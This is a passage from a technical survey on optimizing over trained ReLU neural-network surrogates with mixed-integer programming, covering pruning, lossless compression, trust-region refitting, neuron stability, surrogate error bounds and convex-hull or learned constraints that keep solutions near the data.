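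These networks are far larger than the function requires. Tsay's five-layer networks for the same function had 2,701 parameters, so much of the speedup from pruning comes from removing parameters that were never needed. A fair comparison is therefore with a small network trained directly. Lastrucci and colleagues conclude that a large network, pruned far enough, can match the error of a smaller unpruned one and solve faster. But once they counted training and pruning time, light pruning was usually the best compromise, and the unpruned network remained a sensible choice for users who wanted the highest accuracy. Heavy pruning suits a surrogate that will be used in many solves.

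Pruning also helped on a chemical process. A network with two inputs predicted 13 properties of a plant that turns natural gas into a hydrogen-rich mixture, and the program maximized the hydrogen fraction while limiting the nitrogen. Programs with large unpruned networks often hit the two-hour limit. Sufficiently pruned networks mostly had errors below 1%, and their programs solved in seconds or less. The pattern was the same with the free solver HiGHS. Weight pruning gave most of the best compromises on this problem, whereas on the peaks function it had shared them with SPR. Results for weight penalties also differ between studies. Tsay left L2 out of the larger Ackley tests because L1 had done better, but L2 matched or beat L1 in every comparison here, where the networks were pruned after training.

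### When the network is given

Some users cannot retrain the network. It may come from someone else without its training data, or it may already serve another purpose, such as simulation. In verification, the aim is to check a particular network, and checking a retrained one would not verify the original. These users can still compute tighter bounds or compress the network without changing the function it computes.

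Lossless compression uses stable neurons to shrink a network. A neuron that is always off can be removed along with its outgoing weights. If every neuron in a layer is stable, the layer is affine and can be merged into the next by multiplying the two weight matrices. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds the stable neurons by bounding each pre-activation with mixed-integer programs. The compressed network gives the same output as the original on all allowed inputs, so anything proved about its outputs on those inputs also holds for the original. The method only helps if the network has stable neurons, which is more likely if it was trained with an L1 penalty. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) points out that solving such programs for every neuron doesn't scale to large networks, even when the solver stops each one as soon as it has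 determined the sign of the pre-activation.

Ordinary pruning changes the function a network computes, but a pruned copy can still help find good solutions for the original. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) run the solver on the copy, pass every solution it finds through the original network, and keep the best. They tested this on 160 problems where the goal was to find a small change to an image that would make a classifier prefer a wrong label. With 90% of the weights removed and no fine-tuning, this method found such a change faster than solving the original directly in 92.5% of cases. Some heavily pruned copies helped the search even though they classified images barely better than chance.

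Fine-tuning raised the figure to 96.3%, excluding the time fine-tuning itself took. With that time included, direct solving was generally faster. Removing whole neurons instead of single weights led to more runs that found nothing within the 300-second limit, and fine-tuning after removing neurons usually made the pruned copy a worse guide to the original.

The results were weaker when the task was to maximize the output of a network with random weights within a ten-minute limit. Solving a copy with 95% of the weights removed gave a better input than solving the original network directly in 80% of cases for layers of 200 neurons, but in only 33% for layers of 50.

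The search can find a harmful change to an image, but it can't certify that none exists, because the best bound for the copy may not hold for the original. Correcting the bound would require a limit on how much the two networks' outputs can differ over all allowed inputs, and finding that limit is an optimization problem over both networks at once.

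## Why does a small network fitted to a restricted region keep the problem solvable?

Pruning and training penalties make the program easier while the network still covers every allowed input. Another option is to stop covering them all at once. A planner can fit a small network to a limited part of the input space, called a trust region, find the best input there, and then move the region and repeat. Three claims support the idea that each of these programs stays easy:

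- Over a smaller region a smooth function stays closer to a plane, so fewer linear pieces reach the same accuracy.
- Fewer pieces take fewer neurons, so the program has fewer 0-1 variables.
- Narrower input limits give smaller constants $L$ and $U$, so more neurons are stable and the relaxation is tighter.

The claims about pieces and neurons require a new network for each region, but the claim about constants also applies to an existing network without retraining.

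### How many linear pieces a region needs

Let $f$ be the function that the network approximates, and suppose that the second derivative of $f$ along any straight line stays between $-K$ and $K$. With $n$ inputs, we divide the region into $n$-dimensional cubes of side $s$, and each cube into simplices whose vertices are corners of the cube. On each simplex, we approximate $f$ by the linear function that matches it at the vertices.

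Any point $x$ in a simplex is a weighted average of its corners $v_i$, with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. The approximation at $x$ is the same weighted average of the values $f(v_i)$. If we expand $f$ around $x$, the slope terms cancel, because the weighted average of $v_i - x$ is zero. Only the curvature terms remain:

$$\Big| f(x) - \sum_i \lambda_i f(v_i) \Big| \le \frac{K}{2} \sum_i \lambda_i \|v_i - x\|^2$$

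A weighted average of squared distances is smallest when we measure from the weighted mean, which here is $x$. Measuring from the centre of the cube instead can only increase it. Every corner is at squared distance $ns^2/4$ from the centre, so

$$\text{error} \le \frac{K}{2} \cdot \frac{n s^2}{4} = \frac{K n s^2}{8}$$

For a target error $\varepsilon$, the cubes can therefore have side $\sqrt{8\varepsilon/(Kn)}$, whatever the size of the region. A region of side $R$ contains $(R/s)^n$ cubes, so halving $R$ divides their number by $2^n$. Grimstad and Andersson list the smallest number of simplices that fill a cube, which is 2 for two inputs, 16 for four and 308 for six. Multiplying gives the number of pieces:

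| Side of the region | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cubes | 128 | 65,536 | 80,740,352 |
| 4 cubes | 32 | 4,096 | 1,261,568 |
| 2 cubes | 8 | 256 | 19,712 |
| 1 cube | 2 | 16 | 308 |

A cleverer partition might need fewer pieces, but for some functions the number still scales the same way. One example is $f(x) = x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2$, which has the same curvature everywhere. Subtracting any affine function from $f$ leaves the squared distance from some fixed point, plus a constant. If the approximation is within $\varepsilon$ over a whole piece, that squared distance varies by at most $2\varepsilon$ there. For any two points of the piece a distance $d$ apart, its value at their midpoint is exactly $d^2/4$ below the average of its values at the two points. The midpoint is also in the piece, because the linear regions of a network are convex, so $d^2/4 \le 2\varepsilon$.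 No piece can be wider than $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$, so the number of pieces must grow at least in proportion to $R^n$.

Other functions gain less from a smaller region. Training places small pieces where the data bend sharply and large ones elsewhere, as Grimstad and Andersson point out, so a network over the whole domain doesn't need a fine grid everywhere. If the function is nearly flat except in one corner, and the optimum is in that corner, restricting the region removes only the few large pieces that cover the flat part. A function that jumps has no finite $K$. However small the box around a jump of height 1, any continuous network has an error of at least a half somewhere in it.

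### How many neurons the pieces take

A network with one input and one hidden layer changes slope only where a neuron switches, so a fit with $p$ linear pieces needs at least $p - 1$ switching neurons. Fitting only half the interval takes about half as many.

With more inputs, we can use Hanin and Rolnick's estimate that a network with $N$ neurons and $n$ inputs typically has about $N^n/n!$ regions. If the number of regions falls by a factor of $2^n$, then $N$ falls by half, regardless of the number of inputs. With four inputs, for example, going from 100 neurons to 50 cuts the typical number of regions to a sixteenth and the number of possible activation patterns from $2^{100}$ to $2^{50}$.

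This is a rule of thumb, because a network can't shape its regions independently. With two inputs, 25 neurons in one layer can make up to 326 regions. Choosing a separate plane for each region would take 978 numbers, but the network has only 101 weights and biases.

The halving also assumes that the permitted error stays the same while the region shrinks. A search that closes in on an optimum can't allow that, since the values it has to compare get closer together too. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, give the standard requirement from trust-region theory. A model $m$ is fully linear on a region of radius $\Delta$ around the current point if

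$$|f(x) - m(x)| \le \kappa_f \Delta^2, \qquad \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla m(x)\| \le \kappa_g \Delta$$

throughout the region, with constants $\kappa_f$ and $\kappa_g$ that are the same for every region. The permitted error thus falls with the square of the radius. Setting $Kns^2/8 = \kappa_f \Delta^2$ for a box of side $2\Delta$ gives

$$\left(\frac{2\Delta}{s}\right)^n = \left(\frac{Kn}{2\kappa_f}\right)^{n/2}$$

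cubes, and $\Delta$ has dropped out. Under this requirement a local network doesn't get smaller as the box shrinks, but it doesn't have to grow either. A single network over the whole domain would need ever more pieces to reach the same final accuracy.

With $\kappa_f = Kn/2$, the formula gives one cube, and even a single plane is enough, because $f$ differs from its tangent plane by at most $Kn\Delta^2/2$ inside the box. A plane needs only $n + 1$ evaluations of the function and no 0-1 variables. A ReLU network is therefore worth the extra computation only if it stays accurate over a much larger box than a plane does, so that the search takes fewer, longer steps.

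### The same network in a smaller box

For a first-layer neuron, the distance between the interval bounds is $\sum_i |w_i| r_i$, so halving every input width $r_i$ halves it exactly. A ReLU never widens a range, so for layer $k$

$$U^{(k)} - L^{(k)} \le |W^{(k)}| \cdots |W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}|\, r$$

where the bars mean that every weight has its sign removed. This limit shrinks in proportion to the box at every depth. The bounds themselves can shrink more slowly. For example, a neuron with bounds −9 and 1 outputs values from 0 to 1. If a box half as wide gives it bounds −4 and 1, its output range hasn't changed. But the bounds never get wider.

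The interval bounding a neuron's pre-activation over the box always contains the pre-activation's value at the current point. Once the interval is narrower than that value's distance from zero, it can't contain zero, and the neuron is stable. So every neuron whose pre-activation isn't exactly zero at the current point becomes stable in a small enough box. If no pre-activation is exactly zero at that point, the whole problem becomes a linear program.

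Optima tend to lie where some pre-activations are exactly zero. A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches, so with $n$ inputs, a unique peak inside the box must be at a point where at least $n$ neurons switch. If fewer did, there would be a direction through the peak along which no neuron switched. The output would be linear along it, so the peak could not be unique. Shrinking the box around such a peak therefore always leaves at least $n$ neurons unstable.

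The example network, $y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x - 2)$, shows both effects. Over inputs from −1 to 3, its relaxed maximum was 1.5 instead of 1. Now allow only inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. The first pre-activation, $z_1 = x$, lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron is always on and $h_1 = x$. The second, $z_2 = 2x - 2$, lies between −1 and 1, so this neuron keeps its 0-1 variable. The relaxation requires $h_2 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge 2x - 2$, which gives

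$$y = x - h_2 \le x, \qquad y = x - h_2 \le 2 - x$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $2y \le 2$, so the relaxed maximum is 1, at $x = 1$, and the solver doesn't have to branch. Boxes of other sizes around the same point behave as follows:

| Allowed inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Relaxed maximum of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | unstable | unstable | 1.5 |
| −0.5 to 2.5 | unstable | unstable | 1.25 |
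| 0 to 2 | always on | unstable | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | always on | unstable | 1 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | always on | unstable | 1 |

The relaxation is exact once the box excludes negative inputs, so shrinking the box further doesn't help. The second neuron switches at the peak, so it is unstable in every row.

Tighter bounds add to the effect of a smaller box. The neuron $\max(0, y - 1.2)$ is never on, but interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 0.3 when inputs run from 0.5 to 1.5. The box must shrink to 0.8 to 1.2 before interval arithmetic is enough to prove the neuron off. With linear programs, the proof works even on the box from 0 to 2.

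A smaller box also contains fewer linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of regions per unit of volume for random weights, so the bound for the whole box falls by a factor of $2^n$ when its side halves. Plate and colleagues argue that solving time depends strongly on the number of regions over the domain of interest, as well as on the size of the network. To reduce that number without retraining, they run sample inputs from the domain through the network and shift the biases of neurons that are almost always off, or almost always on, until these neurons are stable. They also merge neurons that switch on and off together. In a chemical plant design with three embedded networks, this cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. More neurons should qualify for these changes in a smaller box, because fewer boundaries cross the samples.

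Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect on their engine problem when they confined the inputs to the convex hull of the training data. The emissions predicted by a five-layer network were highly nonconvex over the full range of fuel and engine speed. The constraint left only a narrow part of that range, and they describe the constraint as a mild convexifier. They based this on a plot of the function and did not measure the effect on solve time.

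### What happens to solving time when only the region changes

Verification provides a direct test of this effect, because researchers often solve the same problems on the same network for several sizes of permitted change to the input. The tests of partition-based formulations described earlier did this for classifiers of digits and photographs. The table shows how many problems out of 100 Gurobi solved within an hour using the big-M encoding.

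| Network | Smaller region (total change) | Solved | Larger region (total change) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 5 | 100 | 10 | 97 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 100 | 2.5 | 92 | 5 | 38 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.25 | 68 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Photographs, 2 layers of 100 | 5 | 62 | 10 | 23 |

Only the permitted change differs within a row, so these tests show the effect of region size alone. In the first row, where the solver finished nearly every problem, the average time still rose from 58 to 432 seconds when the region doubled. In these problems, the solver had to find the most damaging change. Proving robustness is instead hardest at moderate region sizes, because in a large enough region the solver can easily find a mislabelled image and stop.

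When the inputs are restricted to a small region, very few ReLUs may be able to switch between active and inactive. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), about 312 of a classifier's 48,064 ReLUs were possibly unstable for inputs in a small box around an image, and solving time depended much more on that number than on the total. But *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports that some problems with few 0-1 variables still took a long time to solve.

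### The search as an algorithm

A search that combines the restricted box with refitting goes as follows, for a function $f$ to maximize:

1. Choose a starting input $x_0$ and a half-width $\Delta$ for the box around it.
2. Evaluate the real function at a set of points in the box, and keep any earlier points that lie inside it.
3. Fit a small ReLU network $F$ to these points.
4. Compute $L$ and $U$ from the limits of the box, and solve the mixed-integer program over the box together with the problem's other constraints. Call the solution $\hat{x}$.
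5. Evaluate the real function at $\hat{x}$ and compare the gain with the predicted one:
$$\rho = \frac{f(\hat{x}) - f(x_0)}{F(\hat{x}) - F(x_0)}$$
6. If $\rho$ is clearly positive, make $\hat{x}$ the new $x_0$. If $\rho$ is close to 1 and $\hat{x}$ is at the edge of the box, enlarge the box. If $\rho$ is small or negative, stay at $x_0$ and shrink the box.
7. Return to step 2, unless the predicted gain or the box has become negligible.

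For example, if the network predicts a gain of 2 and the real gain is 1.5, then $\rho = 0.75$ and the search moves. If the real function gets worse by 0.3, the search stays, halves the box and adds the failed point to the data. When a surrogate appears in a constraint, the evaluation in step 5 must also check that constraint.

Some inputs are yes-no choices, such as which riser a well feeds, and a box around a 0-1 variable can't be halved. A linear constraint can limit the number of choices that may change instead. If $a_i$ are the variables and $a_i^0$ their current values, then

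$$\sum_{i:\, a_i^0 = 0} a_i + \sum_{i:\, a_i^0 = 1} (1 - a_i) \le m$$

allows at most $m$ changes.

Refitting can cancel the automatic gain from a smaller box. Training usually rescales the data, and Bian and Xie do this for every new network. After rescaling, a small box is as wide as a large one, so a refitted network with the same number of neurons may have a relaxation just as loose as before. But refitting can make the function simpler to fit. When the box's width halves, the variation in $f$ due to its slope halves and the variation due to its curvature falls to a quarter, so the rescaled data look more like a plane. At a smooth peak the slope is zero, and the rescaled data have nearly the same dome shape in every box. Refitting therefore simplifies the network's task more on the way to the optimum than near it.

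### What refitting studies have measured

Several published methods alternate between refitting a ReLU network and solving a mixed-integer program, but most keep searching the whole domain. *Robot Design With Neural Networks, MILP Solvers and Active Learning* (2020) describes the design of a hydrofoil, an underwater wing, whose scaled force must lie between 0.25 and 0.4. The first solve gave an angle of 24.25 with a predicted force of 0.33, but the simulator computed 0.20. The method added this result to its data, refitted the network and solved again. It needed five networks to reach a design that met the requirement, with a simulated force of 0.36. On one attempt the simulator never finished.

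New data near the proposed solution can also help because few evenly spread samples fall near the corners of the allowed set. In planning problems the optimum is often at a corner, and there may be exponentially many corners. *Alternating mixed-integer programming and neural network training for approximating stochastic two-stage problems* (2023) therefore samples only around the solution the solver has just found, then retrains the network.

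These methods improve the network near the optimum without making the program smaller. *Constrained Discrete Black-Box Optimization using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2021) uses one network over the whole domain and refits it at every step to all the data so far. It suggests that the network could grow as the data accumulate, which would make the programs harder to solve as the search proceeds.

*Simulator-based surrogate optimisation employing adaptive uncertainty-aware sampling* (Liu and Oliveira, 2025) describes the closest match to the algorithm above. The solver returns several good solutions, not just the best one. To find inputs where the network is unreliable, the method runs the network 100 times with a random share of neurons switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. It then samples in small boxes around the good solutions and the ten most uncertain points, updates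 the bounds, and retrains with the first hidden layer frozen. The loop ends when the predicted and simulated values at the solution differ by less than 0.1%.

One of their tests minimized a jet engine turbine blade's highest temperature, which depends on six inputs. The network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each in every round.

| Round | New simulations | Average error on test data | Difference between predicted and simulated optimum |
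|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0.427% | 1.842% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.368% | 0.606% |
| 2 | 96 | 0.299% | 0.387% |
| 3 | 33 | 0.197% | 0.025% |

The error more than halved without any extra neurons, as one would expect if the same number of linear pieces covered a smaller region. But the network also got 429 more simulations and three more rounds of training, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the smaller region.

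Their other test, which includes solving times, maximizes hydrogen from a natural-gas reformer with two inputs, using a network with four layers of ten neurons. They compare this network with one of the same shape that the OMLT package's example trains once on 2,800 points.

| | Refitting method | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 1,158 | 2,800 |
| Training (s) | 1.08 | 18.3 |
| Solving the programs (s) | 0.73, over four rounds | 0.77, one solve |
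| Total (s) | 3.65 | 19.07 |

Both methods found nearly the same plan, with hydrogen fractions of about 0.333 and 0.332. Most of the time saved was in training. Total solving time hardly changed, although each round's solve took only about a quarter as long as the single solve. The two methods used different programming languages, and Liu and Oliveira also compressed their networks. They warn against relying on the exact ratios. Sampling only around the good solutions, without the uncertain points, took 12 rounds and gave a far worse fit.

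Bian and Xie tested whether a neural network is a good local model. They gave each method $100(n+1)$ evaluations on each of 117 test problems, built from 13 functions with 4, 8 or 16 inputs. Their networks had one hidden layer with a smooth activation instead of the ReLU, and none of the methods involved solving a mixed-integer program. The table gives the number of problems each method solved to high accuracy.

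| Method | Solved of 117 |
|---|---|
| Slopes estimated from small steps | 67 |
| The same, with the network's gradient in place of the estimate | 65 |
| The same, with the network proposing extra points that the real function must confirm | 84 |
| Trust region with a quadratic model | 88 |
| The same, with the network proposing extra points | 86 |
| Py-BOBYQA, a published trust-region package | 103 |

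The network helped a weak method when the final decision was based on the real function, as in step 5 of the algorithm, but it didn't help a trust-region method that already had a good quadratic model. Bian and Xie also found that a network's error does not vanish as the region shrinks, so none of their networks was fully linear in the strict sense. Near an optimum, the largest possible gain within a box is about $Kn\Delta^2/2$. Once this is smaller than the network's remaining error, solving the program exactly only finds the input where that error most improves the predicted objective.

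The full quadratic also needs less data, because with four inputs it has 15 coefficients, while a network with ten hidden neurons has 61 weights and biases. The ReLU network has the advantage when the problem also contains routing choices or other whole-number decisions, because its linear pieces fit into a mixed-integer linear program and a curved model doesn't.

An industrial result from August 2026 does not test the local approach, though it looks like strong support for it. *Embedding machine learning directly into optimization* (2026), by the software vendor GAMS, describes a study by McKenzie, Swartz and Corbett of a plant that separates air into its components at very low temperatures. The researchers compressed more than 3,800 plant variables into ten and trained a ReLU network to predict how the ten change over 15 minutes. Planning five hours of operation took 4.05 seconds with the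 network and 3,337 seconds with the full simulation model, and the network's plan had a value within 0.1% of the full model's. The plan also had to stay inside a trust region, which limited an estimate of how far the plant's state strays from the patterns in the training data.

However, the optimization used complementarity constraints and the local solver CONOPT, so there was no branch and bound and no proof of optimality. The trust region was a fixed constraint meant to keep the predictions accurate, not a box that moved with a refitted network. It helped by showing where the plan came close to an operating limit of the compressor and more training data would be useful. The result does not show how fast a mixed-integer program solves in a smaller region.

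None of these studies tests the full argument. The verification tests vary the region but keep the network fixed, and the refitting studies keep the network's size fixed while the data change. A direct test would take boxes of several sizes, find the smallest network that reaches the same error on each, and measure how long the resulting mixed-integer programs take to solve.

### Covering the whole domain with boxes

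A search that moves a box through the domain finds a local optimum. On Ackley's function, it can settle in the nearest dip if the box is narrower than a ripple. A larger box lets the search jump over ripples, because the solver finds the best point anywhere in the box. Restarting from several points also helps. But the proof of optimality covers only the last network in the last box, so the search gives no bound on the function's values elsewhere in the domain.

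Dividing the whole domain into boxes and solving each one does not by itself reduce the total number of linear pieces. Halving every side gives $2^n$ boxes, each with $1/2^n$ of the pieces, so the total is the same. This saves work only if the programs get easier faster than their number grows, or if the search can skip some boxes.

Tsay's solving times for Himmelblau's function give a rough estimate of when splitting the region into smaller boxes saves time. Going from 50 to 75 neurons made the solver take 60 times as long. If time kept changing at that rate, and a box with half the side length needed half the neurons, each small box would solve about 465 times as fast as the original program with 75 neurons. With two inputs there are 4 boxes, so splitting would save a lot of time. With eight inputs there are 256, and the saving would be much smaller. With nine there are 512, and splitting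 would take longer. The rate is only approximate because the 25 extra neurons also added a layer.

Skipping boxes can change this estimate. In the example network, we can split the domain from −1 to 3 into two boxes at 0.5. In the upper box the first neuron is always on, and the relaxation gives a maximum of 1, which $x = 1$ attains. In the lower box the second neuron is always off, and the relaxation limits the first neuron's output to 0.5. Since 0.5 is less than 1, the lower box can't contain the optimum. Two linear programs therefore solve the problem without branching on neurons.

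Splitting the input domain into boxes and optimizing over each one is branch and bound on the inputs instead of the neurons, and it keeps the proof of global optimality if one network covers the whole domain. If each box has its own network, the optima from different boxes can be compared reliably only when the networks' errors are small, and each network needs its own samples and training. When a simulator takes hours per run, generating 256 training sets is infeasible, so the search would have to rule out most boxes before sampling them. If a large network over the whole domain already exists, the small networks can be trained on its outputs instead of the simulator's, which Plate and colleagues call knowledge distillation, but they will then reproduce its errors.

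Local search can also be done without refitting the network. Tong and colleagues describe a method that restricts the usual mixed-integer program to the linear regions touching the current point, solves it, moves to the best solution and repeats. A method that needs less computation solves a linear program for one region at a time, and it does better as networks get larger.

### Many inputs

Halving every side of a domain with $n$ inputs shrinks the region by a factor of $2^n$, but covering the whole domain then takes $2^n$ boxes, or 1,048,576 for 20 inputs. Each of those boxes also has $2^{20}$ corners, and a few hundred samples can reach only a tiny fraction of them. Linear pieces push solutions towards corners, so the solver is likely to choose an input far from any sample. A peak inside a box requires at least 20 unstable neurons, but the 20 binary variables they need are rarely a difficulty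 on their own.

Shrinking the input box can make a fixed network much easier to optimize over, as the 3-SAT network from the earlier section shows. Its maximum over inputs from 0 to 1 is $n/2$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If every input is instead restricted to within $r$ of ½, with $r$ at most 1/6, each clause's sum $s_j$ is at least $3(\tfrac12 - r) \ge 1$, so interval bounds prove that all the clause neurons are off. The remaining neurons add up to the distances $|x_i - \tfrac12|$, and the relaxation gives their exact maximum, $nr$. A single linear program therefore solves the problem, however large the formula.

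The box now contains none of the corners that stand for true or false, so the maximum no longer depends on the formula. But no single box size makes every network easy. If each $x_i - \tfrac12$ is multiplied by 1,000 before it enters the network, the whole 3-SAT problem fits into a box a thousandth as wide, and the restricted program is as hard as the original. This requires input weights a thousand times larger, which make the kinks correspondingly sharper. A network that fits a function of moderate curvature doesn't need such large weights or sharp kinks, and the local argument assumes this.

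## What does the program's optimum say about the real function?

A smaller region or a smaller network makes optimality easier to prove, but the proof shows only that no allowed input gives the network $F$ a higher output. How good the solver's input is for the real function $f$ depends on how far $F$ is from $f$, which the program doesn't measure.

### When the surrogate's error has a limit

Suppose that $F$ differs from $f$ by at most $e$ at every allowed input. Let $\hat{x}$ be the solver's input and $x^*$ the input that is really best. Then

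$$f(\hat{x}) \ge F(\hat{x}) - e \ge F(x^*) - e \ge f(x^*) - 2e$$

The outer steps use the error limit, and the middle step uses the proof that $\hat{x}$ is optimal for the network. The real function's value at $\hat{x}$ is therefore within $2e$ of its best value in the region. If the solver stops with an optimality gap of $g$, this difference is at most $2e + g$.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If two inputs are really worth 10 and 8 and $e = 1$, the network may value both at 9, and the solver may return the one worth 8. In general, the loss has two parts:

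$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}) \le \big[F(\hat{x}) - f(\hat{x})\big] + \big[f(x^*) - F(x^*)\big]$$

The first bracket is the network's overestimate at the chosen input, and the second is its underestimate at the input that is really best.

If the surrogate is in a constraint, such as a toxicity limit $F(x) \le \tau$, the user can require $F(x) \le \tau - e$ instead. Every plan the program allows then satisfies the real limit, but the program may exclude acceptable plans whose real toxicity is between $\tau - 2e$ and $\tau$.

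### Why the test error does not supply $e$

The guarantee depends on the largest error over all allowed inputs, but a test set gives the average error over points that resemble the training data. Suppose the network badly overestimates the function in a pocket that fills one part in 100,000 of the region. There is a 99% chance that a thousand random test points all miss the pocket, so the test error can still be low. The solver has to account for every allowed input, so it finds the pocket if the network's highest prediction is there.

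Samples can bound $e$ if the slopes of $f$ and $F$ are known to be at most $G_f$ and $G_F$, because the error at distance $r$ from a sample is then at most the error at that sample plus $(G_f + G_F)\,r$. With four inputs between 0 and 1, it takes 10,000 evenly spaced samples to put every point within 0.1 of a sample. If both slopes are at most 1, the error between samples can still be up to 0.2 larger than at the nearest sample. With eight inputs, the same spacing would take 100 million samples. The bound also requires $G_f$, which the user of a simulator rarely knows.

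We can compute $e$ exactly when the real function can itself be written into the program. In the controller problem described earlier, for example, the solver found the largest difference between a network and the controller it imitates. Otherwise $e$ is usually unknown. On the oil field, the shallow and deep networks both had average errors under 1%, but the proven optimum was 1.2864 with the shallow networks and 1.3049 with the deep ones.

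### Why optimization finds the errors

A network's output is the real value plus an error, so picking the highest output favours inputs with large positive errors. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have a real value of 10, and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The predictions are off by about 0.4 on average. The solver returns the input with the highest prediction, which is about 11.6 on average, even though that input's real value is 10.

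The errors are often larger outside the data, because a ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond its last kink. Take $f(x) = 4x - x^2$ with $x$ between 0 and 4, and suppose the only samples are at 0, 1 and 2. This network fits all three exactly:

$$F(x) = 3\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1)$$

| $x$ | Real value | Network | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
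| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The solver correctly proves that $x = 4$ is the network's best input, with a predicted value of 6. The real function's value there is 0, its lowest in the range. Between 0 and 2 the network is never off by more than 0.25, so if the search were limited to that interval, the solver's answer would be within 0.5 of the real best. Over the whole range the maximum error $e$ is 6, so the same guarantee allows a gap of 12, which is too large to be useful.

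Maragno and colleagues measured this effect on food baskets for the World Food Programme. The program minimized the cost of a basket chosen from 25 foods while keeping its predicted palatability at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulator supplied the real palatability. The network's mean squared error was 0.001 in validation but 0.055 on 100 optimized baskets, so the typical error rose from about 0.03 to 0.23. Other models did worse, such as boosted decision trees, whose mean squared error rose from 0.006 to 0.250.

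*HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing inductive elements for millimetre-wave chips, describes an "optimization illusion", in which a design meets its target almost exactly according to the surrogate but misses it by a wide margin in the electromagnetic simulation. This can happen even when the surrogate is accurate on held-out data.

In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022), Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues fitted networks with at most 20 hidden neurons to 1,000 noisy samples of each of seven test functions, then minimized the networks. On six of the seven functions, the network's optimum was on average worse than the sample with the lowest recorded value. On one function with four inputs, the real value was 9,026 at the network's optimum and 110 at that sample.

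### Staying inside the data's convex hull

Bounding each input separately doesn't keep the solver's solution near the data. In a wine example from Shi and colleagues, the wine the network rated highest combined high acidity with high pH, although more acid goes with a lower pH both in the data and in chemistry.

Maragno and colleagues instead require the solution to be a weighted average of the samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

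$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Restricting inputs to the convex hull of the data adds one continuous variable per sample and no 0-1 variables. It can also enforce rules that nobody wrote down. In one chemotherapy problem, 0-1 inputs record which drugs a regimen contains. An average of zeros and ones is 0 or 1 only if all the samples in it agree, so the hull allows only drug combinations that an earlier trial used.

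With the hull constraint, the network's error on the optimized food baskets fell back to 0.001. On data with 121,589 samples, the constraint raised the average solving time from 14.9 to 28.4 seconds for the network and from 0.5 to 60 seconds for boosted trees. Splitting the samples into 50 clusters and solving a program for each in parallel cut the time for boosted trees by 89%, and the best basket cost less than 0.25% more on average. Clusters also exclude the empty space between groups of samples, which a single hull would include.

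The hull can exclude the real optimum. In the example with three samples, it restricts $x$ to between 0 and 2, and the solver finds the true optimum at 2. Had the samples been at 0, 0.5 and 1, the solver would have stopped at 1, where the real value is 3 instead of the 4 reached at 2. Maragno and colleagues therefore tested a hull enlarged by a chosen distance. In a simplified version of the food problem, with a decision tree as the model, real palatability stayed near the required 0.5 for enlargements up to about 0.25, while costs fell.

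### Learned limits and distances

Shi and colleagues compared the hull with other ways of keeping the solution close to the data, using linear models, random forests and networks on the seven functions. The table averages over all 210 problems. The unrestricted solution's real value lies some distance from the true minimum, and the third column gives the share of that distance each method removed. The last column gives the reduction in prediction error at the solution.

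| Limit | What it adds to the program | Loss removed | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | a 0-1 variable per leaf of each tree | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| One-class support vector machine | a constraint with exponentials | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Distance to the nearest sample | a 0-1 variable per sample | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Distance to the data's mean, scaled by its spread | a convex quadratic constraint | 46.2% | 52.4% |
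| Convex hull | a continuous variable per sample | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Distance to the data's main directions | a convex quadratic constraint | 21.3% | 23.3% |

An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that split the data at random. A few splits are enough to separate an outlier from the rest, so the program forbids leaves that are only a few splits deep. The support vector machine learns a curved boundary around the data. The last method in the table probably did badly because it keeps solutions close to a flat surface through the data but lets them move far along it.

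On the function with four inputs, most programs were solved within two seconds, except those with the support vector machine constraint. With a linear model, the global solver BARON ran for nearly the full hour on all ten problems with that constraint and proved optimality on only two. Branching on trees or samples could take longer with a larger network, but these tests did not include one.

The comparison favours all of these limits because the training inputs came from a normal distribution centred on the true minimum, so a solution near the data was also near the minimum. In a second test, Shi and colleagues deleted the samples around the minimum, and the isolation forest still gave the best result in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model. But the minimum remained in the middle of the data, whereas the best plan in a real problem is often at the edge of what anyone has tried. Even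 with the isolation forest, the network's solution was worse than the best sample on two of the seven functions in the main test.

### Ensembles and safety margins

Limits on the inputs can't correct errors inside the data. An ensemble tries to do so by requiring several models to agree. With $P$ models $F_1, \dots, F_P$ of the same quantity, Maragno and colleagues let at most a share $\alpha$ of them violate a limit $\tau$:

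$$F_i(x) \le \tau + M(1 - v_i), \qquad \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} v_i \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad v_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

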